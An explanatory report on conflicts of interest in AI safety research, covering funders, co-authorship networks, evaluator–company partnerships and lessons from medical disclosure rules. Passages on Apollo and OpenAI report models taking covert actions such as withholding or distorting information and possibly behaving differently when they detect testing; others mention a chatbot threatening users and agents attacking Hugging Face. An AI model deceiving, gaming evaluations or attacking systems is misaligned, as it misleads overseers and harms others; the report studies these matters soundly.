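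The Frontier Model Forum ran a similar fund for the industry. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research, which was developing ways to detect scheming by AI agents. A grant from a pooled fund seems to comply with the wording of Apollo's ban on grants from companies it evaluates, but some of the money comes from those companies. Manifund reports that the fund now seems to be winding down.

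Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to a fund that it wholly owns, if shareholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At the June valuation, 5% would be worth about $48 billion, or 26 times the expected philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026. Anthropic has not said how much would go to AI safety, and its main example of what the fund could support is help for workers who lose out because of AI. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. If the fund did pay for outside research on Anthropic's models, the researchers would be studying the company that owns their funder.

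## Who writes papers with whom

Joint papers are another way to measure how small the circle of AI safety researchers is and how close it is to the companies. They show a closer tie than a shared funder does, because co-authors have to agree on what a paper says, while people with the same funder may never have met. Existing studies find that safety researchers mostly write with each other, although the headline figures overstate this. They also find that about a third of recent papers in one large branch of AI have an author from industry.

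### How a co-authorship network works

A co-authorship network is a map that links any two authors who have written a paper together. Suppose three AI safety researchers, Ana, Ben and Carla, write a paper together, which creates three links. Three AI ethics researchers, Dev, Eve and Femi, also write one together, which creates three more. Carla and Dev then write a paper as a pair, which adds a seventh link. The network now has two clusters, which are groups with many links inside them and few to anyone else.

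Six of the seven links (86%) join people in the same field, a pattern network researchers call homophily. If three "safety" labels and three "ethics" labels were assigned to the six authors at random, two linked authors would have the same label 40% of the time. Same-field links are therefore about twice as common as chance would predict.

Carla and Dev are bridging authors, and every path between the two fields runs through both of them. Ana, for example, can reach Eve in three steps, through Carla and then Dev. If Carla left, no path would connect the fields and homophily would rise to 100%.

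The map shows that Ana and Ben worked together, but not why. They may have the same blind spots, or they may be two of the few people who know how to test a model for deception.

### Safety and ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Some of them argue that worrying about a future catastrophe takes money and attention away from these harms. Ethics researchers are therefore likely to criticize safety research, and one who co-writes a safety paper has probably raised some doubts about it before publication.

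Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 (9.5%) matched both. Their co-authorship network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

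They found that 83.1% of links stayed inside one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation leaves out every link to a "mixed" author, meaning someone whose papers matched both sets of terms. Mixed authors made up 51% of the network.

People who work only on safety seldom write with people who work only on ethics. If people in these two groups paired at random, only about half of their co-authorships would be within a field, so they do prefer co-authors from their own field. But about half of the regular authors have some connection to both subjects. That share is probably too high, since one safety paper that mentions "transparency" can be enough to count its author as connected to both.

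Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. According to their abstract, 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the bridging connections. Their detailed results for authors look similar, but so do the results after they shuffled the labels at random:

| Measure | Actual network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
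| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people with very many coauthors, who would be important bridges under almost any labelling of the researchers. The last row is better evidence of a gap between the fields, but two ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be within five links of each other (15.0%) than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher were. At seven links, the difference between same-field and cross-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

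This is decent evidence that specialists prefer to write with each other, but weak evidence that they form a closed group. It tells us nothing about donors, because the study didn't record who paid for the papers. The study also left out preprints (papers posted before peer review) and reports that organisations publish themselves. METR and other evaluators publish much of their work in those forms.

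### Company and university authors

Many papers on language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots, have authors who work at companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers in the field, using name patterns to sort the authors' employers into companies and non-companies. From 2000 to 2024, 27.65% of papers had at least one company author. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was highest at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, at 35%, compared with 18% at workshops.

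Bosten and Kleinberg count every one of these papers as having a conflict of interest, under a definition they call literal and strict. A Google engineer's paper on Finnish grammar would count as much as one that compared Google's translation software with a rival's, although Google has much to gain only from the second. Readers can see the engineer's employer on the first page. But the count leaves out university authors' company grants and consulting work. The association behind these conferences didn't require authors to declare such ties, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest having authors fill in a simple statement or checkbox when they submit a paper.

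Even with so many company authors, companies and universities write together less than chance would predict. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. They compared the share of papers with both kinds of author to the share that random mixing would produce. If a quarter of all authors worked in industry, for example, and every paper had five randomly chosen authors, the chance of getting both kinds would be:

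1 − 0.75⁵ − 0.25⁵ ≈ 76%

The actual share was usually between 15% and 25%. In most months, this was 23% to 37% of the share predicted by their own version of the calculation, or 33% to 47% after they estimated the missing affiliations. They made these estimates because they couldn't classify the authors' employers for 37% of the 2025 papers.

Random mixing is an unrealistic standard, however. Under random mixing, a Stanford student would be as likely to write with a stranger at Google as with their own supervisor. Almost any two kinds of workplace would mix less than that. The trend is more informative. The number of papers more than tripled over the five years, but companies and universities did not mix any more than before.

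*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) looked at funders instead of employers. It identified funders from the acknowledgements in 49,811 conference papers from 1998 to 2022. The data are now dated, since they end in the year ChatGPT came out. The share of papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding.

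Although these differences look large, funding explains little of why one paper gets more citations than another. The correlation between funding and citations was only 0.133. The usual method is to square the correlation, which means funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and colleagues put it at 13.3% because they didn't square the correlation.

The study's title also says that industry-funded papers are more insular, meaning that they tend to cite each other. They did, but only about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups. Papers with public or charitable funding, and papers with no funding, had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group, so insularity is a poor reason to single out industry funding.

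Companies and universities differ more clearly in what they study. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, they selected 1,178 on safety and reliability and had a language model sort them by subject. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. The researchers found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the universities.

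The companies concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and on testing, mostly before release. Universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias. Both groups largely neglected high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. A keyword search for these subjects found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The gap was wider for misinformation, with 8 company papers and 53 university papers. The companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, and the universities published 28, although the companies wrote fewer than half as many papers overall.

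Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' focus on training research to commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk. Both explanations are plausible, but a simpler one is that companies can train frontier models and universities mostly can't, so companies would do more research on training even without those motives. The study is part of a project on the harms of AI's "unrestrained commercialization", funded by the Omidyar Network and two other foundations. Ignoring that tie while examining the companies' ties would be inconsistent, though the study's counts are easy to check because the data are public.

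### What the list of authors leaves out

Three of the four studies of company ties rely on the employers that authors list, and research on social media suggests that this method misses most ties to industry. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They found that 8% of the papers had a company employee as an author. The share rose to 20% when they counted everything the papers disclosed, including funding and acknowledgements, and to 49% when they also searched public records for recent jobs, grants and joint papers.

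Even that figure is probably too low. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics. The researchers also had no way to find shares, unrestricted gifts or most consulting. Their own disclosures include Microsoft funding for a research centre where two of them work.

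Nobody has done the same search for AI safety papers, so the multiple may be different there. But the ties a network misses are the kinds that matter most in AI safety, such as an author's grant from Coefficient Giving, shares in Anthropic, or a company's informal request for advice. For example, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers adjust a model, before its launch, and that work alone would not create a link in the network.

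A good disclosure can also explain a tie that readers can already see. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a paper by people from several organisations, lists three authors from Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI models. Under RAND's conflict of interest policy, the paper also names the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, including new auditing protocols for AI companies. Readers who saw only the company's name might not have realised which recommendations to check more carefully.

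### Evaluators who publish with companies

Apollo Research has published both on its own and with OpenAI. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and published its own paper alongside the company's safety document, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024). In 2025 the two organisations jointly developed tests for scheming. They counted models' covert actions, such as withholding or distorting task-relevant information, across dozens of scenarios. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that they saw such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and in models from Google and Anthropic. They also tried a new training method, which reduced covert actions by up to thirty times, according to *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*.

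Apollo would have struggled to do this alone, because although an outsider can test a finished model, retraining a company's unreleased or closed model requires the company's help. Working with OpenAI let Apollo study a possible remedy as well as the problem. The partnership evidently didn't prevent unwelcome findings. Apollo and OpenAI reported bad behaviour in OpenAI's own models and warned that models may act differently when they detect that they are being tested, which could make the training look more effective than it was.

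Still, a co-author may be a weaker critic later. If a future OpenAI model went through the same training and then deceived its users, Apollo would have to report that a remedy it had helped develop and publish had failed. Joint papers also need wording that both sides will accept, whereas Apollo wrote its separate paper on o1 without OpenAI as a co-author. The partnership is also good for Apollo's reputation, and Apollo's home page displays praise from Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who says he is glad that OpenAI is working with Apollo.

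Scientific journals limit how far back authors must disclose ties, ranging from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*. In their study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues applied these limits and counted joint papers with company employees as ties. Editors should also recuse themselves from handling their collaborators' papers, but 11% of the papers handled by editors with industry ties came from their current or recent co-authors. Medical and grant-review rules often treat recent co-authorship as a conflict too.

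By those standards, Apollo had a recent tie to OpenAI when it assessed the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model for deception and sabotage in July 2026 (listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). If Apollo recused itself, it would be hard to replace. A journal can usually find another editor, but few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming, and Apollo's experience with earlier OpenAI models helps it notice changes. It would be more practical for Apollo to mention the joint work in every later assessment of an OpenAI model, and for an evaluator that had no part in that work to test whether the training method works.

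## Whether funding changes what research finds

Ties between researchers, companies and donors matter most if they change what research finds. The best evidence that they can comes from medicine, where drug studies funded by a manufacturer favour its product more often than other studies do, a pattern known as the sponsorship effect. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for research on AI risk.

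### Drug trials and who pays for them

The standard summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 studies without company funding found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would. The estimate for harmful side effects came from only four papers, and its interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to be useful.

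Poor methods don't explain the gap. Company-funded studies were about as good as other studies at assigning patients randomly, following them up and reporting all the outcomes, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). Cochrane concluded that the standard checks for bias miss whatever causes the gap.

Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Its website still gave the 2017 version in August 2026, and the searches for that version ended in 2015. More recent studies mostly agree with it, but less clearly:

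- *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at trials with industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those with other funders as well.
- In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of the rest. The gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant among trials with the same type of comparison, but these groups were also small.
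- *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry money and the size of the benefit in heart trials. Only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, so it could easily have missed one.

None of this proves that the money caused the difference, since companies might test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. The antidepressant Effexor, for example, beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Effexor's maker funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker was involved.

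Companies funded trials of more effective drugs, so part of the raw gap in results between company-funded and other trials has an innocent explanation. But the companies also chose weaker drugs to compare theirs against.

### How money changes findings without fraud

A funder can influence research by choosing the question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in their paper on industry influence over technology research, give the example of Coca-Cola, which funded extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Tobacco companies similarly promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. The research could be correct and still draw attention away from sugar and cigarettes.

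The choice of patients or competing treatment can also decide the result. In 2001, a trial backed by Pfizer, which makes the antidepressant Zoloft, found that the herbal remedy St John's wort did not work for major depression. An earlier review without company funding had found that it helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Both findings could be true. Critics replied that Pfizer's trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's strongest supporters didn't expect it to help.

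Researchers also choose what to measure and how strong the evidence must be. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta used a lenient statistical threshold in a study of its platform's benefits for well-being. Joint studies by Meta and academics on the 2020 US election were stricter. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that was significant by the usual test (p = 0.015) but not after a correction for testing many outcomes at once (0.076). Such a correction is good practice, but a company can bias the overall findings if it requires stronger evidence for harms than for benefits.

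In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect seems to come mostly from which trials get published. Trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and this link was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor. Oostrom roughly estimates that unpublished trials account for between 50% and 90% of the effect, depending on how many there are. Measurable features of trial design, such as dose and patients' age, explained only about 4%, though with a wide margin of error. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits were changing at the time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

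AI companies can select results in a similar way. Before it released Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and reports only the best score, luck alone raises that score by about 20 points, assuming a typical random variation of 10 points in each score. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the best one's lead would be genuine.

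Finally, funding can influence how a study's conclusions are worded. Cochrane found that conclusions matched the results less often in company-funded studies than in others. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched 25 company-funded network meta-analyses, which combine many trials to compare several treatments, with 25 others. All of the company-funded analyses reached favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the others, even though the size of the reported benefits did not differ importantly between the two groups.

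### Industrial selection

A funder can also change a whole field without changing any individual study. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how companies can do this by funding researchers whose methods already suit the companies.

The main case is a group of heart drugs from the 1970s and 1980s. Irregular heartbeats often precede heart attacks, so many doctors expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard was cautious and wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle found potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views didn't change, and he became an influential figure in the field. A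 large randomised trial eventually showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people or more.

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model in which money can't affect anyone's judgement:

1. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments. The better one works 50% of the time and the worse one 45%.
2. In each round, researchers run trials of the treatment they currently think is better. They update their beliefs from their own results and those of their colleagues, following the rules of probability.
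3. Each researcher has a slightly different method, which can make a treatment look better or worse than it is.
4. A company wants to sell the worse treatment. It pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes that treatment look more than three percentage points better than it really is.
5. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of all the trials.

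Even small amounts of company money made a group of researchers less likely to settle on the better treatment. The company could do this only because the researchers used different methods, which let it favour some of them over others. But those differences sometimes led the group to the wrong conclusion without any company money, so a mistaken consensus doesn't prove that a funder caused it.

In the model, independent money from a public agency made the problem worse if the agency funded the most productive researchers, because company money had made some of them productive in the first place. The group did better when the agency ignored company-funded trials when it judged productivity.

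The model shows that an honest field can go wrong in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real fields. The heart drug case also shows that a field can correct itself, since many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 researchers each run one study of whether a technology is hazardous. Half use a sensitive method that finds a hazard 80% of the time, and half use a stricter method that finds one 40% of the time. Together they report a hazard in 40 + 20 = 60 of the 100 studies.

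A company now pays the second group to run twice as many studies. The first group still reports hazards in 40 of its 50 studies, while the second reports them in 40 of 100. The share of all studies that report hazards falls to 80 out of 150, or about 53%.

Next, a new generation of researchers replaces the old one and copies each method in proportion to its output. A third of the new researchers use the sensitive method and the rest use the stricter one. If the company keeps paying, the share falls to 48%, though nobody has changed their mind. If it stops paying, the share stays at 53%, because the field has already trained its new researchers.

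A donor who prefers alarming results could have the opposite effect by doubling the output of the first group:

| Share of studies that report a hazard | Company funds the stricter method | Donor funds the sensitive method |
|---|---|---|
| Before any funding | 60% | 60% |
| First round with funding | 53% | 67% |
| Second round | 48% | 72% |
| Third round | 44% | 76% |

The original 60% isn't necessarily the right answer. If the hazard is real, the stricter method misses it more often than the sensitive one does, and the donor's money makes the literature more accurate. If there is no hazard, the sensitive method raises more false alarms, and the company's money makes the literature more accurate. To know which funder is misleading the field, someone has to find out which method is better.

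Funding could affect what AI safety research finds by favoring some methods over others. Some researchers test a model for deception in artificial scenarios designed to elicit it, while others might look for it in ordinary use. The first method will probably find more deception. A worried donor may prefer to fund it because it gives early warning, and a company may prefer the second because it reflects what customers experience. Both could give sincere reasons for their choice.

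### The nearest evidence on AI

Research on social media has come closer than research on AI risk to testing whether funding changes findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied papers in leading journals and found that the 10% of authors with the most industry support had 79% of all such support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Industry ties were unusually common in papers about people who share misinformation and unusually rare in papers about platform dynamics. Papers on sharing misinformation received half as many citations each, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics received about the same number of citations overall. This fits the idea that money can increase a topic's influence by increasing the number of papers on it. However, the study couldn't show whether companies had changed researchers' interests or chosen researchers whose interests already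 suited them. It also didn't compare findings within a topic.

For AI, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that words related to social impact were about equally common in company and university papers. That is mild evidence against the idea that companies avoid the subject, but a paper can mention privacy to raise a problem or to dismiss it.

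*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that industry ties bias the evidence on AI. It notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. It also criticises an article that called for strong evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules but didn't list the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The article should have disclosed those affiliations, but they can't explain why the other twelve authors signed it. Casper and colleagues want more regulation themselves, and they don't test whether researchers with industry ties reach different conclusions from those without.

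*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey, found that researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, 5%. That counts against a large effect of working in industry on these estimates, although many people in industry don't work for a frontier company.

Experts' answers differed more by workplace when Pew Research Center (2025) asked them about AI companies themselves. Of the AI experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The company experts may be defending their employers, or they may know more about how companies work. People who distrust AI companies are also less likely to join one.

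In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from one Cambridge fellowship that Field was also affiliated with. The response rate was 10%. Field also didn't ask who funded the respondents.

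### Selection, influence or evidence

If a larger survey found that researchers funded by donors worried about AI are much more worried about it than other researchers, the finding would have three plausible explanations, and more than one could be true.

Selection could make the funded group look alarmed even if no grant changed anyone's mind. People who fear an AI catastrophe apply to donors who share that fear, and the donors fund them.

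Funding may also influence findings. A researcher who needs a grant renewed next year may, deliberately or not, describe a doubtful result as a warning or stop asking questions that could make the danger look smaller.

The third is evidence, since a grant gives people time to study the risk and they may find good reasons to worry. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers who had thought a lot about extinction gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Field similarly found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. But neither result rules out selection, because people who are already worried have more reason to read and think about the subject.

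The same explanations apply to researchers at AI companies who express little worry about risks. They may have joined because they were never very worried, they may have played down risks to protect their jobs or shares, or they may have seen safeguards that outsiders haven't.

### The study that would settle it

A good study would, like Oostrom's, hold the question fixed, by collecting findings about the same AI model and the same danger from researchers with different funders. People who couldn't see the authors' names or funders would then score the results and the wording separately.

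Some of the data and methods needed to study funding effects in AI safety research already exist. Researchers could identify funders from papers' acknowledgements, as Gnewuch and Ruas and their co-authors did. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) includes 248 sources with evaluations of models after release. In 20 of them, a developer reported results for both its own model and other companies' models. Researchers could check whether a model looks safer when its own maker tests it than when a rival or an outsider does. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect when comparing only company-funded trials, where each company had a reason to favour its own drug, so rivals' tests of each other's models may be the best place to look. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* outlines, but does not carry out, a study of who sponsors benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models.

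To tell whether grants change people's views or go to people who already hold those views, researchers would need to know what people believed before they received any money. They could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should start out similar, so if only the winners became more alarmed about AI, the grant probably contributed. Funders such as Coefficient Giving would have to share their records of rejected applications.

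It is easier to study how researchers respond to evidence when they all receive it at the same time, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. If researchers became more worried afterwards regardless of who funded them, that would suggest they were responding to the incident. If only those with worried donors became more worried, it would be more likely that funding had influenced them, although people who already feared AI might also interpret the incident differently.

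The study would need about 270 independent findings from each group of funders to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the worked example (60% versus 48%). Detecting a gap between 60% and 53% would take about 860 from each group. Few questions in AI safety have that many studies, and companies keep some results private. If evaluators registered their tests before running them, as drug researchers do, outsiders could at least count the results that never appeared.

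## What medicine requires, and whether disclosure works

Medicine has dealt with company money for decades, and critics of AI evaluators often cite its rules as the standard. Authors disclose their financial ties to journals when they submit papers, companies report their payments to the government, researchers register trials before they begin, and panels that write treatment guidelines bar members with conflicts of interest from voting. Each rule addresses a different problem, and each has gaps. Experiments also suggest that disclosure, the most common of these remedies, helps readers less than its popularity implies.

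### The journal editors' form

Many medical journals have authors fill in a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE 2021). The form has thirteen items. One covers all support for the paper itself, with no time limit. The other twelve cover the past 36 months and include grants, consulting fees, paid travel, shares, gifts, and unpaid posts in advocacy groups. Under the instructions, authors should take a broad view of which ties are related to the paper. For example, someone who writes about how common high blood pressure is should list ties to every maker of blood pressure drugs, even if the paper doesn't mention the drugs.

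Medicine's disclosure rule covers ties to nonprofits as well as companies if the paper could affect their interests. Under this rule, an AI safety researcher would list a grant from Coefficient Giving, a consulting fee from Anthropic, and an unpaid seat on the board of a group that campaigns against AI development. The same form could address concerns about both company money and donors.

ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* also requires authors to state the sponsor's role in the design, analysis and writing, and any restrictions on publication. In an AI evaluation, that statement would have to mention a company's right to redact. ICMJE (2026) added in January that when academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data.

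In medicine, an author with a conflict of interest can publish after disclosing it, but a peer reviewer or editor with one should withdraw. It isn't obvious which rule suits an AI evaluator. METR's report on Anthropic is research, so disclosure might be enough, but Anthropic and the public also use it to judge the company, which is a reason to ask for recusal.

The form shares a gap with AEF-1, the AI evaluators' own standard. *Withholding conflicts of interest*, a critique of the draft form in a medical ethics journal, objected that it ignored future conflicts and intellectual biases. It added that many of the form's authors had failed to declare relevant potential conflicts of their own. The 2021 form has a final item for "other" interests, but no question about job negotiations. An evaluator negotiating for a job at Anthropic could therefore fill in the twelve specific items truthfully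 without mentioning it. The form would be better at revealing past consulting, since it asks about consulting fees directly.

### Checking declarations against payment records

Journals usually have to rely on authors to disclose their conflicts of interest. ICMJE treats deliberate omission as misconduct, but an editor can't punish an omission that nobody notices. Open Payments, a public US government database, makes omissions easier to find because it relies on companies to report their payments rather than on doctors to remember them.

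According to the *Data Overview* (2026) from CMS, which runs the database, 1,833 companies reported $14.67 billion for 2025 in 17.07 million records. That is 11% more than the $13.18 billion first published for 2024. About $9.5 billion was for research, $3.9 billion was for other payments such as fees and meals, and the rest was shares and other ownership interests. The reporting threshold is low, at $13.82 for a single payment in 2026. Companies must also report smaller payments once they add up to more than $138.13 in the year.

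Researchers have used these and similar records to check what authors declared. The table counts only people or papers for which the records showed a tie.

| Study | With a tie in the records | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* | 149 American doctors with more than $100 in payments | 121 (81%) declared nothing |
| *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* | 165 speakers and co-authors at surgical meetings with significant ties | 82 (50%) declared nothing |
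| *Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate* | 23 reviews of an ADHD drug | 8 (35%) declared no conflict |
| *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* | 116 authors of studies of bowel disease drugs | 27 (23%) left out some or all of their payments |

The studies set different thresholds, which probably explains some of the spread. In the pelvic mesh study, 54 of the 121 silent authors had received between $100 and $1,000, and a few lunches could cost that much. The surgical study counted only ties judged significant, so its result is more worrying. Its summary sounds better, reporting that 88% of authors disclosed appropriately, because that figure includes the hundreds who had nothing to disclose. Only half of the authors with ties disclosed any, and 37 of those who did still left out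 a company that had paid them.

The database also covers only American doctors, some other practitioners and teaching hospitals, so a statistician or a London surgeon wouldn't appear. The surgical study could include only 683 of 1,588 authors. Companies can also delay publication of some research payments for up to four years.

AI has no equivalent of Open Payments. A register for AI would be much easier to set up, since there are only a few frontier companies. To treat company and donor money alike, it would have to include grants from the large AI safety funders, some of which already publish lists of their grants.

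### Registering trials in advance

Declarations and payment records can reveal who paid for a study, but not that a study is missing. Registration helps people find missing studies because researchers have to describe the trial and its main outcome before they enrol patients. Anyone can later check whether the results appeared and whether the researchers changed the main outcome.

Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began to require registration in 2005 is encouraging. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin found a sharper change among 55 large trials funded by the American government's heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later, after registration had become standard for such trials. Other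 practices changed in the same period, and heart treatment had already improved, which makes further benefits harder to find. But the fall is large, and these trials mostly used public money, so registration may help to prevent selective reporting even when no company has a stake in the result.

### Guideline panels

A guideline panel tells doctors which treatments to use, so one member's bias can affect many patients. *AHA/ACC's Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025), the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, therefore goes well beyond disclosure:

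- Company employees can't serve, and neither can anyone who sits on a company's board or lives with a relative who does.
- At least 51% of the panel must have had no relevant ties for six months before the first meeting.
- Nobody on the panel may add a relevant tie until the guideline is out. Staff check every 90 days.
- The chair can have a small relevant tie but not a significant one, such as shares worth $5,000 or more.

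A member who directs a company's fee to charity must still report it as significant. This is sensible because people can care a great deal about the charities they choose.

The bar on voting also covers ties to makers of competing products, as Bak-Coleman pointed out. A cardiologist who receives money from the maker of one blood thinner could help that company by voting against a competing drug. Conflicted members can still join the discussion, which keeps their expertise available, although a persuasive member can influence colleagues without voting.

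Some of these rules are laxer than comparisons with AI suggest. Someone who stopped advising a drug company seven months before the first meeting counts as having no ties. The committee that approves the finished guideline is exempt from most of the restrictions, and its members vote on the whole document regardless of their ties.

The rules would also not have covered the best-known personal tie in AI evaluation. A panel rule that included the OpenAI Foundation's board would have barred Paul Christiano's wife from investigating OpenAI while he held his seat there. But the restriction on new ties ends at publication, and his appointment became public two weeks after METR's report. Closing this gap would require a cooling-off period after the report as well as before it.

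### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

Payment records can show that a declaration is complete. Researchers have used experiments to test the separate question of whether a complete declaration does any good.

The best-known experiment is in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who got a closer look, advised them. The guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. Others earned more when the guess was too high, and the experimenters told only some of the guessers about this.

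Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The guessers discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guesses were about $14 with advisers who had no conflict, $17 with a hidden conflict and $18 with a disclosed one. Advisers made more money when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden, and guessers made less.

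Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. They may also feel freer to give biased advice once they have given fair warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

The experiment involved students and small sums, and advisers never faced the same listener twice. But rivals and other experts can read a published evaluation, so an evaluator that exaggerates may lose its reputation. Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting conflicts of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers who could choose whether to take on a conflict were more likely to refuse if they would have to disclose it.

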